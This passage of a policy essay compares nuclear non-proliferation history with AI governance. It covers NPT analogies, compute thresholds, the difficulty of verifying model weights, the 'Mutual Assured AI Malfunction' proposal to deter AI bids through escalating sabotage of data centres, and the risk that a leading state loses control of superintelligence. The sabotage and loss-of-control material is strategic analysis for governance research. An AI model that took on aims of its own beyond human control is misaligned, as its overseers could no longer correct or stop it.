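Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, come closest to the subject of restraint in *Insights from nuclear history for AI governance* (2025). As Hatz summarises their argument, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put dangerous nuclear work under an international body, because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. The NPT became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to limit the spread of the bomb. Boudreaux and colleagues think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share some idea of "AI stability". They also warn that rivals will see an agreement as unfair if it locks in one country's lead.

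Rivals strong enough to refuse an AI agreement that locks in another state's lead probably would refuse it. But the NPT locked in the lead of five states, and Argentina joined it after denouncing it for decades, because staying out had left the country grouped with states of poor reputation. Middle powers might accept an unequal agreement on AI for the same reason, once the states leading in AI had settled it between themselves.

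In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) compared five security arrangements, including the IAEA, the START treaties and the Biological Weapons Convention. They concluded that verification is essential. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons until defectors exposed it. They also found that agreements attract members by sharing a technology's benefits.

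The nuclear cases show more about how agreements hold together than about why states want them. Argentina and Brazil were visiting each other's nuclear plants years before they agreed to binding inspections, and Sweden gave up its weapons plans without inspectors forcing it to. Verification helps a state convince others of its restraint, but the state needs other reasons to want restraint. Sharing a technology's benefits can also help a state keep open the option of building weapons. South Korea, for example, used the NPT's promise of civilian technology to defend its purchase of a French reprocessing plant.

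### What might hold a middle power back

If security determines whether states forgo powerful technologies, a state without leading AI needs another way to protect itself against an adversary that has it. It could rely on a protector it trusts or get guaranteed access to that protector's models and chips. Hatz describes one such proposal, "Chips for Peace", under which members would regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits and restrict the supply of chips to outsiders. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager propose an "NPT+", which would limit the spread of advanced AI, set rules for its use and share its benefits.

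Access to AI may reassure an ally less than a garrison does. Withdrawing troops takes months and everyone can see it, whereas a company or government can cut off access to a model at once. Reactor fuel can be cut off in a similar way. The United States withheld it from South Africa, even for reactors under safeguards, and lost much of its influence there. An ally that feared a cutoff would have reason to keep some AI capacity of its own.

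Threats to cut off supplies also work badly when there is another seller. The United States needed French and Canadian help to stop South Korea's reprocessing plant, but it can hardly expect Chinese help in restricting AI. According to NIPP (2026), an American security research institute, the Trump administration rescinded a rule on exports of AI technology two days before it was due to take effect, arguing that the rule would have stifled innovation. In July 2025 the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and offered to share technology with other countries.

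How much protection a middle power needs depends on what advanced AI can do in war. James Fearon argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that even AGI would not make a disarming nuclear strike reliable or a missile defence perfect, because the target state could use decoys or other means of delivery and the attacker could never test the whole plan. If Fearon is right, a state under an American nuclear guarantee loses less by having no leading AI of its own. But Karl Mueller points out in the same volume that leaders act on what they believe a rival's AI can do, and they may believe it can do much more than Fearon argues.

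Solingen's theory expects exporters and banks to oppose a bomb because it would threaten their trade and investment. If domestic coalitions like these also decide AI policy, the same groups should be among AI's keenest supporters, since AI attracts investment and exporters want to use it, and there is no market penalty to restrain a government from developing it.

But a state can want to use AI without wanting to build the most advanced systems. In the 1960s, cheap American enriched uranium undercut the Swedish reactors that were supposed to supply plutonium, and Sweden had to promise not to use the uranium for weapons. Cheap foreign models could similarly undercut a national AI project. Commercial interest would then push a middle power towards renting AI, unless its own companies had a real chance of catching up with the leaders.

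If norms are what restrain states, there must be acts that others can recognise as crossing a line, such as a nuclear explosion or the secret separation of plutonium. AI improves gradually, which makes such a line harder to draw. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) observes that even the oldest and crudest bomb transforms a state's position, while the value of AI depends on how well it performs. The article allows that superintelligence might be an exception if it gave its first owner a lasting advantage.

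One possible line is the amount of computation that a company uses to train a model. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, discuss thresholds such as 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Anyone can understand such a number, but better methods keep reducing the computation that a given ability requires. Suppose the requirement halves every year, which is an invented rate:

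computation needed after three years = 10²⁵ ÷ 2³ = 1.25 × 10²⁴

Developers could then build the same system with an eighth of the computation and stay well below the threshold. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that experts revise the threshold regularly. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb is a more stable measure. Swedish estimates of the plutonium needed fell as the scientists learned more, but there is a physical minimum.

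AI also differs from nuclear weapons in that it "has not yet caused mass deaths", as a chart in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) puts it. This difference may matter less than it seems, because by Sagan's account the bomb still carried prestige more than a decade after Hiroshima and lost it only after powerful states had sponsored the NPT. A norm against superintelligence would need similar sponsors, and the American government currently treats leadership in AI as an achievement.

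### Copies, inspectors and companies

The nuclear powers could limit the spread of the bomb because they controlled materials that others needed. AI Frontiers finds no equivalent in AI. Advanced chips come closest, since one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates their manufacture and relies on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. But smugglers have brought large numbers of restricted chips into China, and Chinese manufacturers have a strong incentive to catch up.

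A finished model is also easy to copy, because its weights, the numbers it learned in training, are a computer file. Some developers publish theirs for anyone to download. According to AI Frontiers, states will have far less reason to stockpile restricted chips if open models that quickly follow the leading ones are good enough for most business uses and core military functions. A middle power could then get much of what it wants from AI without a programme of its own, so it would give up less by not building one. It would also acquire a kind of latency, even if it had not sought it.

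Copying also defeats the accounting that inspectors use for uranium. Argentine and Brazilian inspectors can balance a plant's accounts because removing a kilogram of uranium leaves the plant with a kilogram less. Someone who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so nothing is missing. For the same reason, a state could not prove that it had destroyed its last copy, whereas South Africa proved that all its bomb uranium was accounted for. Inspectors can count chips, and Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a world register of them, but a count does not reveal what the chips are computing.

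In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses look almost identical and are spread throughout the economy. Inspectors would have to see algorithms, training data and plans for use, which could expose a country's commercial and military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe argue that governments accepted nuclear inspections because a visit to a power station reveals little about a country's non-nuclear forces.

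The contrast is real but somewhat exaggerated. Brazil also had secrets to protect. It screened its centrifuges, and the IAEA settled for inspecting the pipes around them. Hatz cites work by Mauricio Baker, who thinks verifying AI could become about as manageable as nuclear verification if states focused on chips and prepared the methods early. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, suggests that nuclear-style governance may suit AI that is seriously dangerous, needs substantial resources and relies on physical assets that inspectors can monitor. Training the largest models meets the last two conditions, but running a small downloaded model meets neither.

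Governments ran the nuclear weapons programmes, and Sweden's government could effectively end its programme by refusing a budget request. Private companies build the leading AI systems, mainly to sell them, so a government that wanted to stop AI development would have to restrain a profitable industry.

In Sagan's domestic-politics model, scientists who want a bomb persuade politicians to build one. In September 2026 the heads of two competing American AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, instead urged the United States and China to pace development. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) discusses the commitments they and others made. But their competitors have different interests. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had called in August for measures to speed up American innovation and slow the country's rivals. The Council on Foreign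 Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* warns that the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

### Deterring a bid by threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose an AI counterpart to preventive strikes. Rivals would sabotage any state's aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI, and the expectation of sabotage would deter such bids. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. The attacks would escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to strikes on data centres and perhaps wider hostilities.

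In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain why they expect states to behave this way. If AI systems began to design their successors without human help, one state might leap ahead and develop weapons that nobody could resist, and no rival would trust its promise not to use them. The data centres are exposed to attack because they cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to be built underground easily. Hendrycks and Khoja compare the plan to the American strikes on Iran's nuclear programme.

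The comparison with Iran also shows a weakness in the plan. Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when Israel bombed their nuclear sites, but the United States and China both do. An open attack on either country's data centres could start a nuclear war, so the plan depends largely on covert methods.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours halting the development of superintelligence, doubts that covert methods are strong enough. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. AI developers could restart training from a saved copy. In the war games its author has seen, sabotage slowed both sides but never stopped either.

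A simple formula shows why this matters. Let q be the chance that sabotage stops the project, V the value of success, and C whatever the state loses if it is stopped, compared with never having tried:

expected gain from trying = (1 − q) × V − q × C

If a state weighs only V, the value of completing its AI project, q, the chance that sabotage works, and C, the further loss it suffers if sabotaged, the threat of sabotage deters it if C is greater than V × (1 − q) ÷ q. If sabotage works nine times in ten, C need only exceed a ninth of V. If it works half the time, C has to exceed V, which might be the value of world dominance. Attackers would then have to threaten much more than the AI project itself, which is the dangerous escalation that MIRI fears. Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that a state that gives in loses its programme anyway, so it loses little more by being sabotaged. C is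 then close to zero, and only near-certain sabotage would deter the state.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would be useful even if it failed to deter, because a determined state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project and would reveal its intentions by refusing to negotiate. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that if projects became resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would remain, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want states to avoid hardening their projects in ways that look like escalation, but a company seems very unlikely to leave its most valuable property exposed for this reason.

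The two sides also disagree about when to act. Hendrycks and Khoja think fully automated AI research would warrant sabotage. They expect it to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond, and they think some ambiguity about the line is useful. MIRI objects that automation increases gradually and that this line comes very late. It prefers to draw the line when advanced chips are made or concentrated in data centres. Nuclear experience supports the earlier line, since the Americans stopped South Korea by objecting to a reprocessing plant, years before there was any plutonium for a bomb.

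Hendrycks and Khoja hope that deterrence will lead to inspections. Iran accepted limits in 2015 in return for sanctions relief, but after the 2025 bombing it shut inspectors out of the damaged sites. The threat of force may help bring about inspections when a state is also rewarded for accepting them, but using force can end them, at least if the state has not been defeated as Iraq was in 1991. The United States and China would each need a believable promise from the other not to exploit its restraint, and nobody has worked out what that promise would be.

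Mueller suggests that China's leaders might let the Americans reach AGI first instead of sabotaging them, then steal or copy the results and try to put them to better use.

### Whether a leading state would stop

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) finds "no clear example" of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The nuclear record supports this finding. The United States and Russia reduced their arsenals by treaty but kept enough weapons to destroy each other. South Africa dismantled its bombs when they had lost most of their purpose and no rival was about to overtake it.

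In the nearest precedent, which failed, the United States seriously discussed giving up the nuclear monopoly it held until 1949. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) studies this episode, covering 1944 to 1951. According to Hatz's summary of the findings, support for the Baruch Plan faded because of growing hostility between the superpowers, worries about sovereignty, too much secrecy and American domestic politics. The episode shows that a leading state can consider giving up its advantage in a time of alarm, though the alarm was short-lived.

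Fear of losing control of advanced AI gives a leading state a reason to stop that it never had with nuclear weapons, which can explode by accident but do not pursue aims of their own. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) lists three dangers of racing: a rival may win, the race may cause a war, or the winner may lose control of what it has built. A government that took the last danger seriously could stop out of self-interest, much as Erlander decided that a bomb would make Sweden less safe. But Sweden could avoid the dangers of having its own bomb by not building one, whereas an American president who expects China to build superintelligence anyway may see little safety in stopping alone.

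Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, American restraint would be less risky than its opponents claim. The American government has talked as if a race were under way. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and President Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in September 2026.

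Trump was then about to meet the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) said that fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of their agenda, and did not rule out an agreement. Forlini (2026), in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, wrote that both leaders seemed uninterested. Analysts in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* saw distrust between the two countries as the main obstacle. Later that month, other world leaders at the United Nations called for a slower and better coordinated race. Responding for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, Aguirre (2026) welcomed this in *Statement* but asked for practical solutions.

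Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration has said it is determined to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning the AI race. Even a president who favoured restraint would probably not want to fall far behind China. To show restraint without falling far behind, the United States would need a way to check what Chinese developers were doing, and China would want the same access to American developers.

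*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes a draft treaty that could postpone superintelligence for decades. The paper acknowledges that governments will not adopt the treaty soon and proposes approaching it in stages. Such a treaty would have to bind the states leading in AI first, whereas the NPT required most of its members to forgo a weapon they did not have and let the five that had already tested one keep theirs.
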